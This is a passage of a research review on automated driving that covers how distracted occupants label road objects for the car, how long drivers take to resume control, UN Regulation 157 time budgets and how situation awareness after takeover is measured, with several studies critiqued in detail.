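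The same analysis lists 0.56 degrees of freedom for the arithmetic, but a factor with two settings, on and off, always has 1. The researchers seem to have applied a correction meant only for factors with three or more settings. This did not affect the probability they report, 3.56 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches an ordinary test with 1 and 39 degrees of freedom.

These mistakes do not change the main result, because the averages, standard deviations and t-tests agree with one another and do not depend on the disputed effect sizes. It is safe to conclude that a second task on the same screen made people slower and less reliable at naming objects, even when the objects were simple and the questions expected. The experiment does not establish how large the effect would be in a car. It also does not show that distracted people see objects incorrectly, since late answers and slips of the finger could account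 for many of the failures.

### Occupants who name signs for the car

Researchers at Ulm University had tried the same kind of hand-off in a driving simulator two years before Colley and colleagues extended it. In *CooperationCaptcha* (Walch, Colley and Weber, 2019), 28 people watched film of a real drive through small towns and countryside while playing a Tetris-like game on a phone. About 10 seconds before the car reached an object it could not classify, such as a road sign or a traffic light, it beeped, slowed down and showed a picture of the object on a touchscreen. People had to tap the right label in a list in one version, and press a microphone button and name the object aloud in the other.

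Tapping took 3.97 seconds on average and speaking took 5.43. People needed 3.2 seconds just to press the microphone button, and then had to decide what to say. One spent nearly 7 seconds explaining that a sign was about the town and didn't matter for the journey. Others said only "sign", which was correct but too vague to help the car identify which sign it was.

When people tapped, they labelled 87.5% of the objects correctly. Yet 25 of the 28 said they barely looked at the road, or not at all. They looked at the picture on the touchscreen, answered and presumably went back to the game, which most of them hardly ever paused. This works well enough for a sign whose meaning is printed on it, but it failed for a flashing traffic light, because a still picture can't flash, and for objects whose meaning depended on where they stood. People also struggled with unfamiliar signs and signs that closely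 resemble many others.

A correct label is therefore weak evidence that the person knows what is happening on the road, which matters if the car later needs them to do more than label objects.

Colley, Askari and colleagues (2021), in *ORIAS*, replaced the still picture with live video. They also tried a version in which the occupant chooses what the car should do, such as "slow down", instead of saying what the sign is. Twenty people aged 21 to 29 rode through a simulated German town and met the same eight signs with each version. There was no distractor task and no other traffic.

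People were better at naming the sign than at choosing the action. On average, they gave the exact right label for 6.75 of the 8 signs, but the exact right action for only 4.5. When Colley and colleagues also accepted "irrelevant" or "ignore" where those answers made sense, the averages rose to 7.30 for labels and 6.80 for actions. People also found choosing an action more mentally demanding and trusted it less. One would expect this if choosing an action requires understanding the surroundings as well as the sign. For example, one participant would have told the car to ignore a sign warning of children because there were none in sight, which nobody could tell from the sign alone.

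People chose an action faster than they identified the exact sign in one case, a yellow sign that does not apply to ordinary cars. They could tell at a glance that it was irrelevant, but needed longer to pick it out from several similar versions. A car that asks for more detail than it needs can therefore slow the driver's answer for no benefit.

The Berkeley experiment was crude, but it is more useful on distraction than either Ulm study because it tested the same people on the same task with and without the distractor. Comparing the two Ulm studies doesn't show the effect of distraction, even though only the 2019 participants were playing a game. People with nothing else to do took 5.86 seconds to name a sign in ORIAS, while people playing the phone game took 3.97 seconds to tap a label in CooperationCaptcha. The game did not cause the faster responses. The signs and screens were different,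 and CooperationCaptcha had a 7-second cut-off that removed the slowest answers.

ORIAS might also be less accurate in practice than it was in testing, where the correct choice was always among the first two options. Software that can't identify a sign may well offer a list without the right answer, and a distracted person in a hurry might then tap the closest match. Colley and colleagues call for tests with wrong suggestions and with a secondary task.

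### When an answer makes the car less cautious

How much harm a distracted answer can do depends on how the car behaves while it waits. In the design by Colley and colleagues, the car approaches the unknown sign at 50 km/h from 100 metres away and holds its speed for 4.4 seconds. If it still has no answer, it brakes gently for another 5.6 seconds and stops at the sign, so the occupant has 10 seconds to respond. An occupant who takes the average 5.86 seconds answers when the car has slowed to about 37 km/h and is about 21 metres from the sign. A delay of several seconds therefore makes the trip slightly longer and perhaps annoys the driver behind.

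Colley and colleagues suggest that the car should reject implausible labels, such as a 100 km/h limit in a town. This check would not catch a wrong answer that is plausible, such as "50" in a town where the sign says 30.

Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction*, limited the mistakes a person could make. When the system could not confidently predict whether a pedestrian would cross, the car braked as if they would. The person only had to cancel false alarms, within 6 seconds of a request. If the person didn't answer, the car stopped unnecessarily, but nobody was in danger.

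Eighteen participants tried this in a simulator while playing Tetris on a phone, with extra snacks for the three best scores. They played for at least 90 seconds before each request so that they were absorbed in the game. Some pedestrians stood by the road looking at a phone or facing away, and others were about to step out. The table gives the share of trials in which the car ended up responding correctly, by how the participant intervened.

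| How the person stepped in | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|
| Pressing the accelerator, without seeing what the car had recognised | 89% |
| Pressing the accelerator, with a display of what it had recognised | 87% |
| Pressing a button on the steering wheel | 79% |
| Touching the pedestrian on a screen | 91% |

The button did badly, although it required only a single press and should have been the easiest to use. Kuribayashi and colleagues think this was because people had to look at the pedestrian in one place and respond in another, while the touchscreen put both together. If so, the screen's layout may also have caused some of the Berkeley errors, since the object, the legend and the keys were all in separate places.

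The dangerous errors were those in which the pedestrian crossed and the car did not yield, which happened in 8 of 53 trials with the button and 4 of 53 with the touchscreen. These numbers are small, and distraction may not explain all of the errors, because some participants complained that the simulated pedestrians were hard to read and the experiment had no condition without Tetris for comparison. The car's cautious default prevented this kind of error when the driver gave no answer, but not when the driver promptly gave a wrong one. In the full design, emergency braking would catch such mistakes, but the experiment left it out.

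People's preferences are a poor guide to which design is safest. The participants liked the button best of the four methods, although it was the least accurate. In a survey by Pant and colleagues, 49 of 56 people wanted the car to keep them in the loop when it was uncertain. This is some evidence of what they would accept, but little evidence of how well they would answer.

Other designs rely on the driver for information that the car's sensors cannot get. In *Cooperative Overtaking*, Walch, Woide and colleagues had drivers approve an overtaking manoeuvre when a slower car ahead hid oncoming traffic from the vehicle's sensors. A camera image on a touchscreen cannot replace looking at the road here, because the camera has the same blind spot. A distracted driver who taps "approve" out of habit would be confirming that the road is clear without knowing whether it is.

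### Where asking the occupant stops being useful

*Hybrid Eyes* (2022), which describes a system in which drivers help the car predict what others on the road will do, raises two objections to asking people for labels. One is that a fast-moving vehicle leaves little time for an answer. The ORIAS figures support this. At 108 km/h, a car that detects an unknown sign 100 metres away reaches it in 3.3 seconds, and it would need 180 metres to stop at the gentle braking rate that Colley and colleagues assume. On average, people took longer than 3.3 seconds to name a sign in ORIAS or tap a label in CooperationCaptcha. Only the Berkeley players' single key press would fit within that time. At their average speed of response, the car would be about 35 metres from the sign when they answered while doing arithmetic, and about 46 metres away when they answered without it.

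Those times also come from people who were expecting simple questions and got about three a minute. An occupant watching a film would first have to look up and work out why the car is beeping, so asking them for a label at motorway speed is unlikely to work unless the car can detect objects much further ahead or has already begun to slow down.

The other objection is that the car can prompt occupants for help only when its software detects uncertainty, and object-recognition software can misidentify an object with high confidence. Better interfaces and more attentive occupants would then help only if someone happened to be watching the road and noticed the mistake unprompted.

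## How long distracted drivers take to resume control

When telling the car what is on the road isn't enough, the driver has to take control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

Those studies produced 520 average times, one for each group of drivers in each condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. In one of the faster conditions, drivers took 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which conditions researchers chose to test. Of the conditions whose urgency Zhang and colleagues could classify, three in five were highly urgent, meaning a collision was at most 8 seconds away or drivers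 were told to react as fast as possible.

### What makes takeovers slower or faster

Zhang and colleagues compared the conditions in three ways, since each method has weaknesses that the others partly make up for.

The within-study analysis compares pairs of conditions from the same experiment that differ in one respect. For example, if drivers took 2.5 seconds to resume control with no task and 3.8 seconds while holding a tablet, the difference is 1.3 seconds. The researchers averaged these differences across all the experiments that made the same comparison. Because everything else stayed the same, the tablet probably caused the delay. But no comparison included more than 17 experiments, and some included only four.

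The between-study analysis sorts all 520 conditions by factors such as whether the drivers held a device, regardless of which laboratory ran the test. This uses much more data, but the conditions with handheld devices may also have differed in other ways, such as giving drivers more warning.

The third method, a linear mixed-effects model, estimates the effects of several factors at once and allows for the fact that some studies measured longer takeover times overall than others. It predicts the logarithm of the takeover time, so each factor changes the time by a percentage. Holding a device adds 26% and doing a visual task adds 10%.

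The table shows the change in average takeover time according to each method. The mixed model's figures are changes from a baseline of 2.15 seconds, the time for an urgent Level 3 takeover in which the driver hears a sound and has a visual task but nothing in their hands.

| Change in the situation | Within studies | Between studies | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver holds a device | +1.33 s | +1.07 s | +0.56 s |
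| Driver has a visual task | +0.29 s (hands free) | +0.40 s | +0.20 s |
| Driver has plenty of time instead of little | +1.35 s | +1.70 s | +1.28 s |
| Driver takes over for the second time | −1.00 s | not compared | not compared |
| Request includes a sound | −1.41 s (against visual only) | +0.47 s | −0.51 s |
| Request includes a vibration | −1.41 s (against visual only) | −0.44 s | −0.35 s |
| Driver has to allow for other traffic | +0.49 s | +0.26 s | +0.43 s |

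When experiments compared a sound directly with a purely visual signal, drivers responded much sooner to the sound, although at most five studies made that comparison. Across studies, response times were longer where sounds were used, probably because sounds were more common in studies of Level 3, where drivers also tended to have more time and something else to do.

The handheld device appears to add much less time in the mixed model than in the other two columns, partly because the model starts from an urgent situation, where the time is short and 26% of it is a small amount. If the situation is not urgent, the model predicts about 3.1 seconds for a driver without a visual task and 4.3 seconds for one looking at a handheld device. That 1.2-second difference is close to the within-study result.

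Drivers also take longer to resume control when they are given more time to do so. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Doubling the budget from 3 to 6 seconds added about a second and a half to the takeover time and almost as much to the time left over. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel. A long takeover time can therefore mean that the driver was unable to respond faster or sensibly used the available time to prepare.

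The same distinction may explain why they found no consistent effect of age, even in experiments comparing people in their early twenties with people of about 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may be more willing to take over promptly when there is no need to hurry, and less absorbed in their distractor tasks.

The published averages probably understate how long drivers take to resume control, because drivers get faster with practice. They resumed control a full second faster the second time, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. Someone who has to take over from their car twice a year will be closer to the inexperienced drivers in these studies than to the practised ones.

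### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

A time budget has to be long enough for slow drivers as well as average ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the standard deviation of takeover time rise together, with a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that raise the average therefore also tend to widen the spread, so the slowest drivers' times tend to increase by more than the average does.

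A published average and standard deviation are enough to estimate roughly how many drivers would be very late. Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Li, Blythe and others (2018) in which young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over when there was no urgency, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. The calculation below is an illustration because it assumes the shape of the distribution instead of using each driver's time.

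A normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve) is a poor choice here. With these figures, it would have about 2% of drivers taking over before the request. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has no negative times and a long tail of slow ones. Its two parameters follow from the average m and the standard deviation s:

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = ln(1 + 1.79²/3.61²) ≈ 0.220, so σ ≈ 0.469

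μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 = ln(3.61) − 0.110 ≈ 1.174

The share of drivers who take longer than t seconds is then

1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given value. For 5 seconds, the value in brackets is about 0.93, and 18% of drivers are later than that. For 10 seconds, it is about 2.41, which leaves 0.8%, or one driver in 125. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would put only one driver in about 5,600 beyond 10 seconds.

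If a designer set the time budget to the average of 3.61 seconds, about 41% of these drivers would still not have acted when it ran out.

Some evidence supports the assumption that takeover times are log-normal. The assumption implies that the average is about 12% above the median (the time by which half the drivers have taken over), and Zhang and colleagues found almost exactly that ratio in the 14 studies that reported both. But many takeover experiments have only about 20 participants, too few to show directly what happens to one driver in a hundred.

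A small change in the average time can have a large effect on the share of drivers who are very slow. Older drivers in the same experiment took 4.33 seconds on average, 20% longer than the young ones. By the same calculation, 29% of them would take more than 5 seconds, a share more than 50% larger than that of the young drivers.

These readers were under no time pressure, so some of the slow ones were probably just taking their time. Liang and colleagues also list an urgent condition, in which drivers who had been watching a video responded to a sound in 2.23 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.27. The same calculation then puts about 4% of responses later than 5 seconds and 0.1% later than 10. That is much better, but a driver in an urgent situation may not have 5 seconds to respond.

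The slowest responses take much longer when drivers don't notice the request promptly. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the request was only visual, so drivers doing another visual task could easily overlook it. Late detection raised the time by which 95% of drivers had responded from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds.

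Published averages can also leave out the worst cases. Some participants never reacted, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a driver who crashes without responding has no takeover time to include. They caution against using their results to estimate the likelihood of crashes or to choose a safe time budget.

*Tunneled In* (2017) reports a more direct test of how much time drivers need. Thirty people in a simulator played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. The automation then failed abruptly 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a bend. Few of the drivers who had 2 seconds got round the bend safely, while most of those with 5 or 8 seconds did.

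This fits the averages, since a driver who needs 2 or 3 seconds to take over cannot steer through a bend that begins after 2. But even a system that hands over safely to nine drivers in ten would be dangerous on a public road, so success with most drivers is not enough. Everyone in the experiment was playing the game, so the results can't show how many of the drivers given 2 seconds would have managed if they hadn't been playing.

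### Which distractor tasks cost the most time

Jarosch and colleagues reviewed experiments on distractor tasks, grouping the tasks by whether they occupy the driver's senses, body or mind. The clearest delays came from tasks that kept the driver's hands or body away from the controls. The table gives examples from their review and, for comparison, a phone conversation from the list by Liang and colleagues.

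| Distractor task | Compared with | Average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a bag on the back seat | Tasks done facing forward | 5.1 s against 3 to 3.6 s |
| Reading a magazine held in the hands | Playing Tetris on a mounted screen | 5.0 s against 3.5 s |
| Reading a magazine held in the hands | No task | 6.1 s against 4.6 s (medians) |
| Reading on a handheld tablet, then having to steer | Reading on a mounted tablet | 2.8 s against 2.25 s |
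| Reading on a handheld tablet, then having to brake | Reading on a mounted tablet | 3.1 s against 2.9 s |
| Talking on the phone, light traffic, young drivers | No task | 2.76 s against 2.58 s |

The handheld tablet delayed steering by more than half a second but braking by only 0.2 seconds. A driver can brake while holding a tablet but has to put it down to steer properly, which would explain the difference. Another experiment found the same pattern. Having both hands in a bag of shaped blocks delayed drivers by about 0.7 seconds when they had to change lanes, but not when they only had to stop behind a broken-down vehicle.

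Mounted screens delay drivers less. In several experiments, drivers who were reading news, writing emails or watching videos on a screen fixed to the car took over about as fast as drivers with no task. However, they may have seen less of the road before doing so. In a road test reviewed by Jarosch and colleagues, people playing Tetris on a mounted tablet first looked up about 2 seconds later than people listening to an audiobook, but did not touch the wheel or switch off the automation significantly later. The players seem to have made up the time by looking at the road more briefly before taking over, which could lead to mistakes once they were driving.

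Phone conversation has little effect on takeover time. In the experiment in the last row of the table, Körber and colleagues tested young and old drivers in light, medium and heavy traffic, with and without a phone conversation. Averaged over the six comparisons, talking added 0.15 seconds. Going from light to heavy traffic added about a second for drivers who weren't talking. The small effect of talking is consistent with the evidence that phone conversations delay braking in ordinary driving, where the delay was also under 0.2 seconds. A takeover includes so many other steps that a delay of that size is hard to detect.

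Some of the delay is voluntary. In one experiment, drivers earned money for each text they finished typing, and the takeover request came when they had only a few characters left. They carried on with about 70% of the texts and took over with one hand on the wheel. Someone one sentence from the end of an email has the same incentive to finish, and could quite possibly respond faster than they do.

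Monotony can also slow drivers. After 50 minutes of automated driving, people with a monotonous monitoring task took an average of 2.33 seconds to brake, compared with 1.71 seconds for people who had been doing a quiz. Four people in the monitoring group hit the obstacle, against two in the quiz group. After 25 minutes, there had been no difference between the groups. A distractor task can therefore take drivers' attention off the road but also keep them awake enough to respond, and the balance may change during a long journey.

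### Why studies of distraction disagree

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, surveyed 143 papers and concluded that researchers still have no consensus on how distractor tasks affect takeover time. They suggest that complex tasks generally cause longer delays than simple ones, and they count reading and watching videos as simple. This is hard to reconcile with the magazine results above, since a driver reading a magazine has to put it down even though reading it may demand little of memory.

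Another apparent disagreement comes from Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*. In a simulator in Beijing, drivers either watched entertaining videos and answered questions, or read the news and sent messages. The car asked them to take control 5 seconds before they had to act. The type of task made no significant difference to their reaction time (p = 0.659; if task type had no effect, differences at least this large would still arise by chance about two times in three).

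This result doesn't show that distraction is harmless, because the experiment had no condition without a task and so could not measure how much doing a second task affected drivers' responses. Both tasks were visual and involved responding to something on a screen. The experiment timed how long drivers took to press a "takeover" button, whereas other studies time steering and braking. The analysis also excluded 15 of the 42 participants because of problems such as incomplete eye-tracking data, and the remaining 27 could easily be too few to detect a real difference between the two tasks.

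Wan and colleagues did find that the two tasks had different effects on drivers' eyes in the 5 seconds before the request, as measured by pupil size and the average length of fixations and of the quick eye movements between them. A score based on those three measurements helped a computer model predict whose reaction would be slow. The model was right 82% of the time, but the test set had only about 22 trials. If the result holds up, eye measurements may predict slow reactions better than the type of task does.

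Urgency accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Jarosch and colleagues found that differences in takeover time between tasks shrink when the situation is critical, because everyone reacts as fast as they can, and grow when drivers have time to finish what they are doing. An experiment with a broken-down car 6 seconds ahead and one with a roadworks sign half a minute ahead can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether reading a magazine slows drivers down. Distraction may still affect drivers in urgent situations by making them take over less carefully, which takeover time does not measure.

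Whether a study finds an effect can also depend on which time it measures. In one experiment, people texting on a handheld tablet took 1.78 seconds to get their hands on the wheel, compared with 1.33 seconds when the tablet was mounted, but their overall takeover times did not differ significantly.

Experimenters usually assign drivers a distracting task. In one study, drivers took over in 2.4 seconds when they had chosen their own task and 3 seconds when the experimenter had assigned one of the same kind. People who choose can pick something they find easy to drop, so laboratory tasks may exaggerate the delay for some drivers, though not for someone who chooses an absorbing film.

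The evidence is fairly firm that turning away from the controls or holding something delays drivers most, by roughly half a second to a second and a half. It does little to rank the other distractions. Looking at a mounted screen adds perhaps a few tenths of a second on average, and the effect of conversation or mental effort alone is too small or too variable for these experiments to establish.

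### Simulators and real roads

Nearly all of these times come from simulators, and only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, which could make them slower to respond.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared response times in a simulator and on the road. Twenty-six people drove in the simulator, and twelve others drove a Tesla Model S on English motorways using its Level 2 Autopilot. Every 30 to 45 seconds, when nothing dangerous was happening, a voice prompted them either to switch the automation on or to resume control. The median response time was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. The slowest response took 25.75 seconds in the simulator and 15.41 seconds on the road.

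Driving on a real road rather than in a simulator may not explain the whole difference of a second and a half. Drivers in the simulator had to press the right button on a touchscreen, while Tesla drivers could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also done extra training for insurance purposes. The very slow responses are less alarming than they look, because all the drivers were told to take over only when they felt it was safe.

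Eriksson and colleagues argue that simulators are still valid for comparing conditions, and cite a correlation of 0.97 between simulator times and road times. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds because they sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before pairing them, which guaranteed that the two lists would rise together. It does show that the times had a similar spread in both settings, with a few very slow responses in each. But because the experiment did not vary distraction, it cannot show that a distractor task which delays drivers in a simulator would also delay them on a road.

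Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, tested how drivers take over a real car. Fourteen people sat at the wheel of a Toyota that drove itself along a closed, straight track. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled them to take over. Each person took over with no other task and with three different tasks, at both 30 and 50 km/h.

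| Task | Takeover at 30 km/h | Takeover at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | 0.76 s |
| Naming the colours of words on a phone aloud | 1.23 s | 1.13 s |
| Feeling for screws in a bag of chocolate balls | 1.41 s | 1.38 s |
| Typing a text backwards on a phone | 1.60 s | 1.35 s |

The typing task nearly doubled the takeover time at 30 km/h. Because the same people did every task, this delay reflects the task rather than differences between drivers. As in the simulator results, tasks that occupied the hands slowed drivers the most. The times were much shorter than the usual 2 or 3 seconds, but putting a hand on the wheel counted as taking over, there was no other traffic, and every request came after the same 30 seconds, so people could see it coming. Drivers also responded faster at 50 km/h than at 30 in every condition except the bag search, where the difference could be chance. Morales-Alvarez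 and colleagues suggest that drivers felt more at risk at the higher speed.

Other road figures come from people who were supposed to be watching, so they are of little use for estimating how quickly an owner would respond after half an hour of reading. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The average was 1.14 seconds overall and ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by company. Eriksson and colleagues quote a figure of 0.84 seconds for Google's professional test drivers.

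Drivers can also be slow to respond on real roads. People reading magazines or reaching into the back seat took 5 seconds to take over in real traffic, in a car that appeared to them to be driving itself. When Gold and colleagues repeated a critical simulator scenario on a test track, they found similar response times. The simulator results therefore seem a reasonable guide to which tasks cause delay, but not to how many seconds a particular car should allow.

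### How much time the rules allow

UN Regulation 157 gives Level 3 drivers a standard transition period of 10 seconds, which is longer than the 6.4-second average time budget in Eriksson and Stanton's review. About one in a hundred of the readers in the illustration above would need more than 10 seconds. The UK's Department for Transport has nevertheless questioned whether the period is long enough for drivers to take back control safely.

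The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, a speed at which a car travels 167 metres in 10 seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the adoption of an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which a car travels 361 metres in the same time. The amendment also added provisions for lane changes and for the minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a safe stop. The amended regulation took effect in January 2023.

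A car can give 10 seconds' notice of a motorway exit or the end of a mapped area, but not of something it has only just detected. At 130 km/h, an obstacle detected 200 metres ahead is 5.5 seconds away, and many drivers would need most of that time just to take over. The regulation therefore requires the car itself to deal with imminent collisions, which it defines as those the car could not avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². At that rate, a car stops from 130 km/h in about 130 metres. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend developing longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles instead of trying to make drivers take over faster.

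The regulation's safeguards cover some distracting tasks much better than others. It requires the driver to be in the seat, belted and available to respond, and it requires built-in displays to switch off at a transition demand. Research reviewed by Jarosch and colleagues supports the display rule, as drivers reacted faster when their task disappeared from the screen at the moment of the request. But the car cannot switch off a paperback or, in most cases, a phone, and handheld objects cause longer delays than mounted screens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not be allowed handheld tasks if a takeover might be urgent.

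The requirement that the car can stop by itself greatly reduces the danger from the slowest drivers, for whom no practical time budget would be long enough. Stopping is still a last resort, because a car that stops on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it. Wu and colleagues warn that several automated cars stopping at the same time could cause congestion or further accidents.

Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a system that meets the regulation, in 2021. The company announced it for the S-Class in 2022, for use in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, describes such lane-keeping systems as among the first on the market that let a driver safely hand over control.

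### How much warning Level 2 cars give

The 10-second period does not apply to Level 2 cars, whose drivers must supervise throughout. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two production Level 2 cars on a closed site in Chengdu. They drove the cars into bends at up to 120 km/h and towards stationary obstacles at 60 or 100 km/h.

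Neither car issued a takeover request in any of the tests. On the bends where the cars drifted out of the lane, they gave lane-departure warnings between 0.42 and 0.79 seconds before leaving it, and the lane-keeping function switched off as soon as the warning sounded. The undistracted people on the Austrian test track, who knew that a request was coming, needed about 0.8 seconds just to put a hand on the wheel.

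Neither car recognised or warned of an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box at 60 km/h, and the test drivers had to intervene.

Li and colleagues based the tests on real crashes. In October 2022, a car using a Level 2 navigation system left a Chinese motorway by a curved ramp at 111 km/h without slowing down. The steering assistance cut out 2.4 seconds before the car hit the guardrail, and the driver got no warning. The driver braked and steered 0.75 seconds before impact, or about 1.65 seconds after the steering assistance stopped. That is faster than the average takeover in most of the experiments, but it was too late to prevent the crash.

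Li and colleagues conclude from their tests that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds' warning to avoid an obstacle and 1.87 seconds to correct a drift out of the lane. Neither number is a reliable minimum. They obtained the first by adding 2.72 seconds, the overall average from Zhang and colleagues, to 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when their test drivers intervened. An average is a poor basis for a minimum because many drivers are slower. The 1.40 seconds also partly reflects the instruction to intervene when a collision was 2 seconds away or less.

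The figure of 1.87 seconds has a more basic problem, because it adds the same 1.40 seconds to the 0.47 seconds of warning that one of the cars gave before leaving its lane. The length of that warning does not show how much warning a driver needs. The test drivers were also young, experienced and fully attentive, and the researchers did not test distracted drivers for safety reasons. A driver looking at a phone would need longer in either situation.

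## What drivers notice and get wrong after a takeover request

Drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they know what is happening on the road. *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) compared drivers who had often looked up before an emergency with drivers who had hardly looked up. Both groups reached the wheel equally fast, but those who had hardly looked up braked later and crashed more.

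### Fast hands and wrong manoeuvres

In a moving simulator at Daimler, the 89 drivers typed short texts and searched the web on the car's central display while the car followed an SUV at 120 km/h. Two easy takeovers, each with 12 seconds' warning, got them used to the system. After about 26 minutes, the SUV changed lanes only 50 metres before a broken-down vehicle. The car sounded a warning and began to brake gently, with 4.9 to 6.6 seconds left before a collision. A line of cars was passing on the left, so the only safe response was to brake.

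Zeeb and colleagues grouped the drivers by where they had looked in the last minute before the warning. The 20 who looked at the road least glanced at it about once, and their longest spell without looking averaged 44 seconds. The 33 who looked most glanced up about 12 times, and their longest spell without looking averaged 9 seconds. Drivers took about 0.7 seconds to look up after the warning and 1.1 seconds to touch the wheel, with no significant difference between groups. But those who had looked least started braking after 2.31 seconds, compared with 1.63 for those who had looked most. The car travelled roughly 20 metres in those extra 0.68 seconds. Nine of the 20 drivers who had looked least crashed (45%), compared with five of the 33 who had looked most (15%).

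Only two drivers in the experiment hit the broken-down vehicle. All the other collisions were with cars in the left lane. Those drivers had apparently steered around the obstacle without realising that the lane beside them was full, and steering sooner would not have helped them.

The drivers decided for themselves how often to look up, so the experiment doesn't prove that looking up prevented crashes. Careful people may both check the road more and brake sooner. The comparison of braking times also seems to include 27 drivers who were already looking at the road when the warning sounded, which would have let them react sooner.

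A later experiment by Zeeb and colleagues avoided some of these problems by including a group with no distractor task. Seventy-nine people took over in four less urgent situations. Writing an email, reading the news or watching a video made no difference to how soon their hands reached the wheel, and little or none to how soon they intervened. But after taking over, those who had been reading or watching a video strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane than the control group. This error is small, but measuring only takeover time would not have revealed it.

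### How researchers measure situation awareness

Mica Endsley, who proposed the usual definition of situation awareness, divided it into three levels: perception (seeing what is there), comprehension (understanding what it means) and projection (anticipating what comes next). Researchers can't observe any of these directly, and each way of inferring them misses something.

One way to measure drivers' situation awareness is to freeze the simulation and ask them what was on the road. Endsley's version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, includes questions on all three levels of situation awareness. Similarly, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people traffic videos of different lengths and asked them to recreate the scene. According to the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), people needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce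 the layout of the traffic, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own. By that standard, many drivers who take over within the 10 seconds that UN rules allow at Level 3 would not yet know which cars were gaining on them.

Freezing a simulation to ask drivers what was on the road tests memory as well as awareness. A driver may respond correctly to a car whose position they couldn't mark on a diagram a moment later. Participants also learn from the questions what to look out for next time, and the freeze interrupts the process the researchers want to study.

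Eye trackers record where drivers look without interrupting them. The Department for Transport describes an experiment by Vogelpohl and colleagues in which distracted drivers resumed control fairly quickly but took up to 5 seconds longer than undistracted drivers to first glance at the side mirror or speedometer. But where people look doesn't always match what they notice. They can look at something without taking it in, as drivers on the phone did with billboards, and they can notice brake lights without looking directly at them.

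Researchers can also stage a hazard and record whether the driver spots it in time. The hazard should give a clue before it becomes an emergency. For example, a driver who glances at the gap in front of a parked van has understood that someone might step out, even if nobody does. Researchers can test only the hazards they thought of, and a driver who slows down everywhere may pass without having spotted any.

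The choice of manoeuvre is closest to what matters for safety, but it is weak evidence of what the driver knew. A driver who brakes hard at every takeover request would have survived the emergency in the Daimler simulator without knowing that a car was alongside, while one who understood the situation perfectly might still have steered badly.

Finally, researchers can ask drivers to rate their own awareness, but a driver who has overlooked a motorcycle has no reason to give a low rating.

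### The UK government's experiment

Lacuna Agency, a research company, worked with University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University to combine several of these measures in a study for the Department for Transport. The study's title refers to the British legal term "user-in-charge", which means someone in the driving seat who need not watch the road while the car drives itself but must be able to take over.

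The researchers recruited 97 people and analysed data from 87 of them, 63 at UCL and 24 at Loughborough. Each person did eight trials in a motorway simulator, six with a distractor task and two without. The car drove itself for two to four minutes, then beeped and displayed an instruction to take control. Participants were asked to do so "as soon as you feel ready and safe", within 30 seconds, and then drove for another 30 seconds.

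In one scenario, the car was travelling at 68 mph when it reached a roadworks sign. About 20 seconds after the takeover request, an overhead gantry showed a 50 mph limit, and the driver had to slow down. In the other, the car was travelling at 37 mph in heavy traffic. The congestion then cleared, and the driver had to speed up with the other cars. No sign showed the change, so the driver had to notice what the other cars were doing.

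The table shows the share of participants who completely stopped each task and put it away before driving, and the average time from first touching the controls to reaching 45 mph when the congestion cleared.

| Distractor task | Put away, UCL | Put away, Loughborough | Time to speed up, UCL | Time to speed up, Loughborough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film on a phone in a cradle | 16% | 44% | 7.0 s | 6.2 s |
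| Tetris on a handheld phone | 12% | 83% | 8.7 s | 4.9 s |
| Magazine | 90% | 96% | 7.1 s | 3.6 s |
| Word search or Sudoku | 80% | 83% | 7.1 s | 4.0 s |
| Sipping water | 88% | 88% | 4.9 s | 4.3 s |
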